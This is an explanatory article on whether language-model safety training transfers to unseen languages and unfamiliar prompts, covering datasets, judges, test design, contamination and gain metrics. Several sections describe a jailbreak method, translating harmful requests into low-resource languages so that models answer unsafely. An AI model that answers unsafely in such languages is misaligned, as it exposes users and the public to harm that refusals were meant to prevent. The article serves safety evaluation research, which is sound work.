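# Do safety improvements in language models carry over to unseen languages and unfamiliar scenarios?

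## What is a safety improvement, and why might it fail in other languages?

A large language model is a program that generates text, and chatbots built on these models now answer people in dozens of languages. Developers give the models further training, called safety training, meant to make them refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. For example, a model should refuse to give bomb-making instructions and should respond carefully to someone who writes about self-harm. A safety improvement, or safety gain, is the fall in a model's rate of unsafe answers from before this training to after it.

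Safety training usually uses examples that are in a few languages, mainly English, and cover a few kinds of request, but users write in many other languages and make many other kinds of request. Researchers call it transfer when a safety improvement also appears in a language or situation that the safety training didn't cover. They have been testing for transfer since about 2023, with mixed results.

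### From raw text to refusals

Language models are first pretrained on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Most of what a model can do in Thai or Swahili comes from this stage, as does its knowledge of harmful subjects, which the web also covers. A model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to refuse requests consistently.

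Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler of two common ways to make a model safer. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. For harmful prompts, the good answer is a refusal. Developers also include ordinary questions with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals can start to refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal.

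Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on prompts that each come with two answers, one the developer prefers and one the developer rejects. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the likelihood of each measured against a frozen copy of the original model. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate "reward model" to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO needs no reward model, which brings it close to ordinary supervised training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, lists as an open question how well a model trained this way generalises beyond the kind of data it trained on.

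In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a safety dataset with more than 4,000 preference pairs in each of 12 European languages. For every harmful prompt, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies.

SFT and DPO train the model only on the prompts in the training set. The model uses the same parameters for every language, so refusals it learned in English may well carry over to Korean, but neither method guarantees that they will.

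### Who decides that an answer is unsafe

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. Some studies also count unintelligible answers.

Every such figure depends on a judge, the person or model that labels the answers. Human judges are slow and expensive, and a test in ten languages requires readers of all ten, so most studies use a model. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran two "guard" models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and used a third model to settle the cases where the two disagreed. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, translated each answer into English with Google Translate and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the translation as safe, unsafe or invalid. Invalid answers are incoherent or unrelated to the question, so they are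 neither refusals nor real help.

Two studies checked these labels against human judgements. Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human labellers and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. (Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree.) Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, used ChatGPT, and human checkers found 88.5% of a sample of 1,400 labels correct. They also tried GPT-4 and found that a more capable model is not always a better judge. When people examined 100 answers on which the two models disagreed, ChatGPT was right in 76 cases and GPT-4 in 24, mostly because GPT-4 had marked 70 safe answers as unsafe.

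Later checks of model judges against human annotators are less reassuring. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of South Asian languages, bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o came to a kappa of about 0.64. This is only loosely comparable with the earlier 0.86, because the annotators chose among four labels and some disagreements concerned borderline cases. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, found that model judges typically matched human annotators more than 85% of the time but did noticeably worse in Igbo, a Nigerian language. This weakness matters because doubts about safety are greatest in languages like Igbo.

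High agreement can also be misleading. If 95% of a model's answers are safe, a judge that labeled every answer "safe" would agree with careful humans 95% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) documents this inflation, and also finds that judges agree more on whether an answer is a refusal than on vaguer matters such as cultural sensitivity. Combining results across languages can also hide differences between them. One study in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found a correlation of 0.948 between judge and expert grades for two languages combined. The correlation could be that high even if the judge were excellent in one language and mediocre in the other.

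### Languages with much text and languages with little

A high-resource language has a lot of text available for training, and a low-resource language has little. Deng and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in most pretraining. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers by their count, but it is low-resource because the classification doesn't consider the number of speakers.

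Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) provide a finer scale in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. Concerned that language technology covered only a handful of the world's 7,000 or more languages, they sorted languages into six classes, from 5, "the Winners", with ample labelled and unlabelled data, down to 0, "the Left-Behinds", with almost no digital text.

Studies differ in which languages they call low-resource. In the RefusEU experiments, the low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, while in Deng and colleagues' main test it is Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The amount of training text in a language also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues point out that Chinese, generally considered a high-resource language, made up only 0.13% of the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 2. A claim that safety is weak "in low-resource languages"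 is therefore hard to interpret unless it lists the languages.

### The 2023 finding

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages raised GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers from under 1% to 79%. The 79% counts every prompt that drew an unsafe answer in at least one of four languages; the highest rate for a single language was 53%. They called the failure mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's abilities had extended to languages that its safety training had not. According to Deng and colleagues, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed mismatched generalisation as one of two ways safety training can fail. The other is a conflict between a model's capabilities and its safety objective.

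Mismatched generalisation can make a model unsafe in languages that it handles well enough to be useful but that its safety training did not reach. A model that can barely write a language does little harm in it, even if it rarely refuses. When Deng and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 2 in Bengali, only 1.3% of its answers were unsafe, but 41% were invalid, so the low unsafe rate does not show that the model's safety training worked in Bengali.

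Two other studies published in the same year also found that models gave unsafe responses more often in other languages than in English, though at lower rates than the 79%. Deng and colleagues measured an unsafe rate for ChatGPT of 0.63% in English and an average of 14.92% across the three low-resource languages in their test. For GPT-4, the rates were 0.95% and 10.16%. Wang and colleagues measured 1.0% for ChatGPT in English and an average of 15.9% across nine other languages, with Bengali the highest at 37.4%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 79% because they are per language and the studies used different prompts.

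They also describe models from 2023. Newer models behave differently from those and from each other. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that the open model Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 1% on translated prompts, while another, Olmo-3.1-32B, went from 0% in English to 13.7%. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found that Korean prompts tended to draw less harmful content from recent leading models than English prompts.

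### Three datasets that recur

Two of the 2023 studies produced test sets that researchers still use. MultiJail, from Deng and colleagues, has 315 harmful prompts in each of 10 languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The prompts are tagged with 18 categories of harm. Fifteen come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and 300 from a collection that Anthropic gathered by asking people to try to provoke harmful responses from its models. Native speakers translated the prompts, and other native speakers checked a sample.

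MultiJail uses the same prompts in each of its languages, so a difference between two languages cannot come from one having harder questions. The set is small, however, so each prompt accounts for about a third of a percentage point. ChatGPT's unsafe rate of 0.63% in English amounts to two unsafe answers.

XSafety, from Wang and colleagues, is larger, with about 28,000 prompts. Each of its 10 languages has 2,800 prompts, 200 for each of 14 categories. The team chose English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German because they have many speakers and models could already hold a conversation in them. The benchmark is therefore of little use for studying the smallest languages.

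Thirteen of the fourteen categories come from a Chinese safety benchmark. The team removed prompts tied to China, ran the rest through Google Translate, and paid professional translators to correct the results in two rounds and adapt prompts that did not suit the target culture. The first round changed 15.5% of the text and the second 3.4%. An average over all fourteen categories mixes rather different skills. Seven categories cover familiar topics such as insults, crime, privacy and mental health, six involve manipulative instructions, and one is a multiple-choice test of common sense about physical danger, which needs no judge because it has an answer key.

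The third dataset, from Peking University, is for training. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, with safety labels covering 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. It also contains 166,800 comparisons between two answers to the same question. Annotators, working with AI assistance, judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a developer can pick out the safer answer even where the more dangerous one was more useful. DPO requires comparisons like these, and researchers who want safety preferences in another language often translate this dataset instead of collecting their own. Models wrote most of the prompts (one model produced 63.6% of them), and all the answers come from models related to Meta's Llama. A translation carries these models' habits of phrasing and choice of subject into the new language.

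### A field that works mostly in English

Translation is so common because few safety datasets were originally written in languages other than English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 and found that 113 were only in English and ten only in Chinese. The largest multilingual dataset covered 106 languages, but it was machine-translated from English.

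Research papers follow the same pattern. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops of 2020 to 2024. After irrelevant papers were removed, 118 of those from 2024 studied only English, and 35 studied other languages or several at once. English came up about ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Half of the English-only papers never stated that they had studied English. The survey also looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a technical report. Of these models, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports described multilingual safety training and testing. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it, but then outsiders cannot know which languages were used in training, or whether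 a good result in Hindi is due to transfer.

Two reviews cover safety research beyond English. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, examined 43 papers and sorted their datasets by Joshi and colleagues' classes. Nearly 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the top class, and 7.7% included one from the bottom class. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, started from about 1,500 search results and kept 50. That ratio makes the shortage look worse than it is, since a broad keyword search returns many irrelevant papers. Fifty papers is still not many for most of the world's languages, and the team found African languages especially short of safety tests. The causes they draw from these papers include uneven pretraining, a lack of preference data written by native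 speakers, and tests that miss harms rooted in local culture.

Deng and colleagues tried to close the gap they had measured. They generated 50 English training examples (15 harmful requests and 35 ordinary ones), translated them into the nine other languages of MultiJail, and fine-tuned ChatGPT on the resulting 500. The average unsafe rate over the nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. But all nine were in the training data, and the test used direct requests from a single dataset. The experiment therefore did not test whether the protection extends to a language outside the training data, such as Tamil, or to a harmful request made halfway through a long conversation.

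## What counts as in distribution or out of distribution?

When Deng and colleagues retrained ChatGPT, they tested it only in languages that the new training had covered. Machine-learning researchers would call those languages "in distribution", where a distribution is the pool that examples come from. A test of safety training is in distribution when its prompts come from the same languages and the same source as the training prompts, though the prompts themselves should be new. It is out of distribution when it differs from the training in some respect, and studies vary in which respect they mean.

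### Four kinds of test

A test's language can be seen or unseen, and its prompts can come from a familiar source or a new one. A familiar source is the dataset that supplied the training prompts, with some held back for testing. A new source is a different dataset, usually one that other people compiled by another method. The table shows what each combination tests.

| | Familiar prompt source | New prompt source |
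|---|---|---|
| **Seen language** | Whether the training worked at all, on fresh prompts of the kind it used | Whether the gain extends to requests from another collection |
| **Unseen language** | Whether the gain extends to another language when the kind of request stays the same | Whether the gain survives a change of language and prompts together |

Suppose a developer trains a model on English and Korean prompts and then finds a smaller safety gain in Thai. If the Thai prompts come from the same dataset as the training prompts, the new language probably caused the shortfall. A smaller gain on English prompts from another dataset is probably due to the change in prompts. Testing on Thai prompts from another dataset changes both the language and the prompts, so the developer can't tell from that test which one caused a shortfall.

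The losses from an unfamiliar language and an unfamiliar scenario may not be additive. A model might recognise a familiar type of request in Thai and an unfamiliar type in English, yet miss an unfamiliar type in Thai. Only a study that tests familiar and unfamiliar requests in both familiar and unfamiliar languages can detect this.

A good result on familiar prompts in a language seen in training is the baseline for judging transfer, though it is not itself evidence of transfer. Without that baseline, a poor result in an unseen language such as Thai could mean either that the safety gain didn't carry over or that the training never worked.

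### How real studies fill the table

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,835 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF in ten languages, using a method that makes a model's internal representations of a prompt and its translations more similar. They tested the models on 180 held-out prompts from the same dataset, which they called in-distribution, and on MultiJail, which they called out-of-distribution. Five of MultiJail's languages were in the training (English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili) and five were not (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese). The tests therefore covered MultiJail prompts in both trained and unseen languages, but PKU-SafeRLHF prompts only in trained languages. The team could have filled this gap by translating the 180 held-out prompts into Korean or Italian.

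Even the filled cells are hard to compare. On PKU-SafeRLHF the judge scored each answer from 0 to 10, while on MultiJail it labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid, so a difference between the two results reflects the change in scoring as well as the change in prompts. Comparing seen and unseen languages within MultiJail is cleaner, because the prompts and the judge stay the same, but the two groups started with different ASRs. Before the new training, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, had an ASR of 17.3% in the five seen languages and 8.1% in the five unseen ones. The unseen group was easier because Bengali and Swahili were both in the seen group. A low ASR in the unseen languages after training is therefore not enough to show transfer, which has to be judged by how far the rate fell.

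Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Their main table reports results in ten languages on MultiJail and on 500 translated prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither test set was a source of training prompts, so the table covers seen and unseen languages but has no in-distribution reference. This matters little where the method worked very well. For Llama 3, the average attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail fell from about 21% to 2%, which leaves few failures that the switch to new prompts could explain. Where the ASR stays higher, a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement on XSafety failed to carry over. In a shorter follow-up experiment, Qin and colleagues measured ASR on held-out XSafety prompts to decide which version of each model to keep, but their results table again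 includes only MultiJail and PKU-SafeRLHF.

These two studies also show that the same dataset or language can be in distribution in one study and out of distribution in another. PKU-SafeRLHF is in distribution for Bu and colleagues but out of distribution for Qin's team. Both studies use the same MultiJail prompts in Swahili, which is a seen language in the first study and an unseen one in the second.

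One experiment in the RefusEU study nearly fills the whole table. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a model only on English prompts and tested it on held-out RefusEU prompts in all 12 languages, which covers both cells for familiar prompts. They also tested it on RTP-LX, an outside benchmark available in the same 12 languages, which covers the other two cells. But RTP-LX measures toxic language instead of refusals, so the two tests differ in task as well as prompt source.

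Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, describe their test as "strict zero-shot", a label that fits its prompts but not its languages. The term usually means that a model had no examples of what the test asks for. Their method uses a set of example prompts to calculate a small change to a model's parameters. The test prompts come from a different dataset, but an appendix shows that they translated the example prompts into all eight test languages. They also used the same translation model for both sets, so any quirks in its Bengali or Hebrew appear in both. The test therefore belongs in the cell for seen languages and new prompts, and it cannot show whether the method would help in a ninth language.

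### Why two labels are too few

Sorting tests into four cells is better than calling them all "out of distribution", but each cell still mixes easy cases with hard ones. Italian and Javanese are both unseen languages in Qin's study, but Italian is high-resource and Javanese is low-resource. When safety training omits both, the model has to apply the new behavior to Italian, a language it already handles well, whereas it may not reliably interpret a request in Javanese.

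Relatedness between languages probably matters too. Krasnodębska's team found that safety carried over better between close relatives such as Polish and Czech, or Portuguese and Spanish. The smaller of their two models had an ASR of 1.9% in Portuguese after training on Spanish alone, against 14.9% after training on Lithuanian alone. Latvian is one exception. Its closest living relative is Lithuanian, but the model had an ASR of 13.8% in Latvian after training on Lithuanian and 6.2% after training on English. Because family is one component of distance, listing the languages is more informative than calling them "related" or "unrelated".

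A language can also be only partly seen in training. Bu's team translated only the prompts, so the training data included harmful requests in Swahili but no refusals in Swahili. They compared this method with a rival, for which they translated the answers as well, and with ordinary DPO, which they trained on English alone. One table lists all three under "in-distribution languages", although four of those five languages were unseen for the DPO model.

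Prompts can be unfamiliar in several ways. A test may change only the wording, such as by putting a request for a forged medical certificate into slang. It may cover another category of harm, so that a model whose safety training covered fraud is tested on self-harm. It may keep the category but change the cultural setting, from a national election in the United States to a village council in India, where the institutions and ways of cheating are different. Or it may change the task, so that the model has to send emails or edit files instead of answering a question. A dataset from a new source could differ from the training data in all of these ways or hardly any. For example, two teams that independently collect harmful questions will both end up with questions about drugs and weapons.

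New sources also tend to differ in difficulty. Qin's team described their two test sets as harder than XSafety. Their selection contributed to this, since they kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts for which both recorded answers were unsafe and at least moderately severe. A smaller gain on such prompts might be due entirely to their difficulty rather than to unfamiliarity.

Studies would therefore be clearer if they replaced the labels "in distribution" and "out of distribution" with a statement of what changed and by how much. For languages, this could include the amount of text available, the closest relative in the safety training, and whether the training contained prompts, answers or both. For prompts, it could include whether the harm category, cultural setting and type of task appeared in training. For example, Bu's team could describe its MultiJail test as direct requests from a new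 source, in two high-resource languages (Italian and Vietnamese), two medium-resource languages (Korean and Thai) and one low-resource language (Javanese), all absent from the safety training. Readers could then see that a good average across the five languages may not reflect the result for Javanese.

There is no standard way to measure these distances, such as how far a question about vote-buying is from one about tax fraud, but a rough description is still better than none.

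### When the test content leaks into the training

A test prompt in a new language can repeat content from the training set. Suppose the training set contains an English request for help with stalking a former partner, along with a refusal, and the test contains the same request in Thai. The model has already learned to refuse this request, and only the language is new. This overlap, called content leakage, makes a test of unseen languages easier than it looks. It can also mean that a test intended to use new prompts only uses translations of training prompts.

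Evidence that content crosses languages in this way comes from tests of knowledge. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) trained models on translated benchmark questions and tested them on the English originals. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rose by 5% to 10%, even though the translations were imperfect. Models trained directly on the English test questions scored close to 100%, so training on translations helped, but less than training on the originals.

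Memorising individual prompts may matter less for safety tests than for exams. Each exam question has its own answer, but almost every safety prompt calls for some form of refusal, so a model that has learned to refuse in general would pass anyway. Memorisation may matter more for borderline prompts, where the difficulty is recognising that the request is harmful.

Dividing the data by content before dividing it by language keeps translations of test prompts out of the training set. In their follow-up experiment, Qin's team split the 2,800 source prompts of XSafety 90/10 within each category and kept all translations of a prompt on the same side. If they had split the translated prompts at random, with four training languages, nearly every test prompt would have had at least one of its translations in the training set.

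Repeated prompts cause the same problem within a language, because splitting the data by record could put the same question on both sides of the split. The part of PKU-SafeRLHF that Qin's team sampled from has 8,211 records but only 7,495 distinct prompts, since several records can compare different answers to one question. The team removed the duplicates before sampling.

RefusEU needed a broader rule because its prompts are not translations of one another. Models wrote them separately in each language from the same list of harm categories, criminal activities and writing styles, so a Polish prompt and a Czech one can be nearly the same request without matching word for word. Krasnodębska's team therefore grouped samples from different languages by style and category and assigned each group to either training or testing. The test set has 100 prompts for each of 14 categories in each language,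 and the training set has 2,889 prompts per language. The grouping guards against near-copies of training prompts in the test set, but the team describes its tests as covering the same harm categories as the training.

### Leaving something out on purpose

The most direct way to create an unseen language is to remove it from the training data. In a leave-one-language-out design, researchers train on every language but one, test on the missing one, and repeat this for every language, so the result doesn't depend on which language they chose to test. The drawback is that 12 languages require 12 training runs. Krasnodębska's team did one of these runs, leaving out English. They also did the reverse, training on one language at a time and testing on all 12, which shows what each language contributes alone.

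Neuwinger and colleagues used a less resource-intensive version with a fixed group of unseen languages. They trained in 44 languages and tested in 60, with prompts from HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. After training, the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 1.2 points higher in the 16 unseen languages than in the seen ones. That gap is small across many languages, but an unseen language is more likely to have a close relative among 44 training languages than among four.

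A leave-one-family-out design deals with this by removing all the related languages together. To test Czech, researchers would also drop Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. Other designs leave out a whole resource group. For example, one run in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained only on high-resource languages. But resource level and language family can coincide. RefusEU's high-resource training set consists of English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, all Germanic or Romance. The six low-resource languages it omits are all Slavic or Baltic. If safety is weaker in Slovenian after this training, the cause might be the smaller amount of Slovenian text or the absence of any Slavic language from the training set.

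Removing languages usually removes data as well. RefusEU's full training set has 34,668 samples, the high-resource set has half as many, and the English set has 2,889. A difference between the English-only model and the model trained on the full set could come from the number of languages or from the twelvefold difference in samples. The single-language runs avoid this problem because each uses the same number of samples.

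Leave-one-category-out applies the idea to prompts. Researchers would train on 13 of RefusEU's categories, test on the fourteenth, and repeat this until each category has been tested. RefusEU separates violent crimes from indiscriminate weapons, but a model that has learned to refuse requests about the first has surely learned something about the second. Removing related categories from training together makes the test stricter, as removing a whole language family does.

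The same designs can test methods for predicting failures. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) presents a statistical model that predicts which prompts will draw unsafe answers in which languages. Its accuracy, measured as AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), was 0.940 in the ordinary test and 0.875 when the researchers held out a whole language. The lower figure is the relevant one for predicting failures in a language that has no test data.

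### Models with secret training data

All of these labels depend on knowing what was in the safety training, which outsiders rarely know for commercial models. The study that produced those AUC figures tested 61 configurations of models from five closed families on MultiJail, collecting 1.9 million responses. In 22 configurations, the models were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. This might mean that safety training in English transferred well, or that the developers had also done safety training in Bengali and Swahili. They might even have trained on MultiJail itself, which has been public since 2023. Such results show how safe a model is on those prompts, but they can't show whether its safety training transferred across languages.

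The problem is milder for models with public parameters, but it remains because their developers often keep the training data private. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 93% of the English test prompts before Bu's team began their own training, so it had presumably already had safety training, but outsiders can't tell which languages that training covered. In such studies, "unseen" means absent from the new training. This definition is fair as long as researchers compare the model before and after the new training, since any earlier training affects both versions.

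A benchmark can also become in distribution after publication. XSafety was released as a test in 2023, and by 2026 Qin's team was using it as training data. They disclosed this and tested on other datasets. A company that trains its next model on every public set of harmful prompts might not disclose it, even though the benchmark would then be in distribution for that model. Whether a benchmark is out of distribution therefore depends on the model and the version of the test, and can change over time.

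It is hard to check from outside whether a model has already seen a benchmark. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) discusses models that have seen a benchmark in translation. This changes their English scores, but checks that use only English don't detect it. The paper presents the same questions in several languages and looks for patterns consistent with earlier exposure, which suggest contamination but don't prove it. Other researchers compare scores on the original questions with scores on paraphrases, or keep generating new questions so that the test is always more recent than the model's training data.

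New test questions are easiest to produce in English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that 36% of the languages it surveyed appear in only one evaluation dataset, and that 56% of its entries (each a dataset in one language) rely on translated content. If a developer trains on a language's only test, or on the English original of that test, outsiders cannot independently evaluate the model in that language until somebody writes another test.

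## How is a gain on unseen languages and prompts calculated?

To measure a safety gain in an unseen language, such as Thai, a developer gives the model the same harmful prompts before and after the safety training, and a judge labels every answer. Researchers have several ways of turning the two sets of labels into a number, and these can lead to different conclusions about whether the gain transferred, even on the same data.

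### The formulas

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | unsafe answers ÷ harmful prompts |
| Absolute gain | ASR before training − ASR after training |
| Relative gain | absolute gain ÷ ASR before training |
| Transfer gap | gain in seen languages − gain in unseen languages |
| Worst-language ASR | the highest ASR of any language in the test |
| Variance across languages | the mean squared distance between each language's ASR and the average ASR |
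| Pairwise agreement | for one prompt, language pairs with the same verdict ÷ all language pairs, then the average over prompts |

A fall in the Thai ASR from 20% to 10% is an absolute gain of 10 points and a relative gain of 50%. A fall from 4% to 2% is also a relative gain of 50%, but an absolute gain of only 2 points. The absolute gain is the number of unsafe answers that the training prevents per hundred harmful prompts. It can't exceed the starting ASR, so a language that starts at 4% can't gain more than 4 points, however well the training transfers. Relative gain doesn't have that limit, but it becomes erratic when the starting rate is low. If a language starts with only two unsafe answers, preventing one of them is a relative gain of 50%, and if it starts with none, the relative gain is undefined.

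The same formulas work for unseen prompts. The developer keeps the language fixed and compares the gain on prompts from the training source with the gain on prompts from another source.

Many studies report a different quantity, the ASR in some language minus the ASR in English, for a single version of a model. For example, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports an ASR of 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba for GPT-4o mini, a gap of 23 points. The gap alone can't show the effect of any particular training, because it may have been wider or narrower beforehand. It can also close because the model becomes less safe in English.

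A model can lower its ASR by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, so a gain is more informative alongside a measure of over-refusal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) plots each language's safety gain against its "safety cost", which is how often, on harmless requests that look harmful, a judge preferred the answer of the model without safety training. Most of the non-English languages had a higher safety cost than English.

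### One set of results, two conclusions

Bu and colleagues' MultiJail results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much the calculated gain depends on the formula and on how the languages are grouped. The table covers their ordinary DPO run, which used only English. The first two rows keep the paper's labels, and the last two regroup the same ten languages into those seen and unseen in that run.

| Group | Languages | ASR before | ASR after | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
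|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled in distribution | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili | 17.27% | 10.54% | 6.73 points | 39% |
| Labelled out of distribution | Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai, Vietnamese | 8.06% | 3.62% | 4.44 points | 55% |
| Seen by the DPO run | English | 7.30% | 2.86% | 4.44 points | 61% |
| Unseen by the DPO run | the other nine | 13.26% | 7.55% | 5.71 points | 43% |

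With the original labels, the in-distribution group has the larger absolute gain, but the out-of-distribution group has the larger relative gain. Judging by relative gain would lead to the surprising conclusion that safety improved more in unseen languages than in seen ones. The two measures disagree partly because Bengali (33.0%) and Swahili (30.8%), both in the in-distribution group, had high starting rates.

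The original labels don't fit this run, though. With the correct labels, both comparisons reverse, and the relative gain is larger for the seen language while the absolute gain is larger for the unseen languages.

The relative gains behind the 43% average range from 19% in Swahili to 72% in Vietnamese, which is higher than the gain in English. In the seven unseen languages other than Bengali and Swahili, the average ASR started close to the English rate and fell from 7.94% to 3.58%, a relative gain of 55%. So DPO in English carried over well to those seven languages as a group, but poorly to Swahili.

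The gain also depends on how the languages are averaged. The 43% is the relative gain calculated from the average ASR, in which Bengali and Swahili weigh most heavily because they had the most failures. Calculating each language's relative gain first and then averaging the nine gives 50%. Either method is defensible if the study makes clear which it used.

Whether DPO narrowed the gap with English depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. The average ASR of the nine other languages was 5.96 points above English before the training and 4.69 points above it afterwards, so the difference shrank. The ratio grew, from 1.8 times the English rate to 2.6 times.

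### The worst language, the spread and the agreement

The average ASR can be low while the ASR for one language is still high, so some studies also report the worst-language ASR. In the DPO run it fell from 33.0% (Bengali) to 25.1% (Swahili), so the 7.9-point fall is not the gain for any one language. Worst-language figures also tend to rise with the number of languages tested, because the highest of 60 noisy estimates is more likely to be high by chance than the highest of ten. This makes them hard to compare between studies.

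Variance measures how much the languages differ. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read because it is in percentage points. For the ten MultiJail languages, the standard deviation fell from 9.8 points to 7.4 with DPO.

A low variance means that a model is about equally safe in every language, not that it is safe. Bu's team tested another training method, SDRRL, on the model Gemma 2 with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The standard deviation across ten languages fell from about 26 points to 9, but much of that drop came from the model getting worse in the languages where it had been safest. Its rate of safe answers fell from 96% to 51% in English, and from 82% to 72% on average.

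Pairwise agreement, unlike variance, is calculated for each prompt. Two languages could both have an ASR of 10% but fail on completely different prompts. If a prompt gets a safe answer in nine of ten languages, 36 of the 45 language pairs agree, so the score is 0.80. The score is 1 if all ten answers are safe or all ten are unsafe.

With ten languages and two possible verdicts, the agreement score can't fall below 0.44, because even a five-five split leaves 20 of the 45 language pairs in agreement. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.50 before training, which is close to the minimum. It scored 0.54 after DPO and 0.97 after Bu's method.

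*HerHealthEval* (2026), a test of how models interpret messages about women's health, shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming safer. After one kind of multilingual fine-tuning, a model's consistency score in French rose from 0.54 to 0.98 because it labelled nearly every message as routine, including about 173 of the 174 that warranted a doctor's attention. Variance and agreement are useful additions to the average ASR, but they can't replace it.

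### What 315 prompts can show

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that the model answers unsafely across a population of harmful prompts. The test contains only a sample of those prompts, and a different sample would give a different ASR.

MultiJail has 315 prompts per language, so a small difference in rates can come down to a few answers. After training with Bu's method, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to an average of 0.70% of prompts in the five seen languages and 0.51% in the five unseen ones. That is 11 and 8 answers out of 1,575 each, which is too small a difference to suggest that the model was safer in the unseen languages.

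An ASR of zero also does not mean that the model is always safe. If the true rate were 0.95%, a test with 315 prompts would still produce no unsafe answers about one time in twenty. Results from smaller tests are less certain. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe answers to a set of 50 standard English prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.1%.

The usual way to express this uncertainty starts from the standard error, which for an ASR is

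√(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ number of prompts).

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For English after DPO, the ASR of 2.86% has a standard error of 0.94 points, so the interval runs from about 1.0% to 4.7%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score.

This formula relies on an approximation that needs plenty of data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that on small benchmarks the formula usually gives error bars that are much too narrow. With zero unsafe answers, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the test is perfectly precise. The Wilson interval, one of the formulas that handle rare events better, gives the 7.1% above, and for English after DPO it runs from 1.5% to 5.3%.

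Relative gains are even less certain, since both the numerator and the denominator are estimates. In English, DPO reduced the number of unsafe answers from 23 to 9, a relative gain of 61%. If the two runs were independent samples, the 95% interval for that gain would run from about 17% to 82%. The regrouped comparison is the right one for that experiment, but it has only one seen language, with few failures, so we can't conclude from it that English really gained more than the other nine languages.

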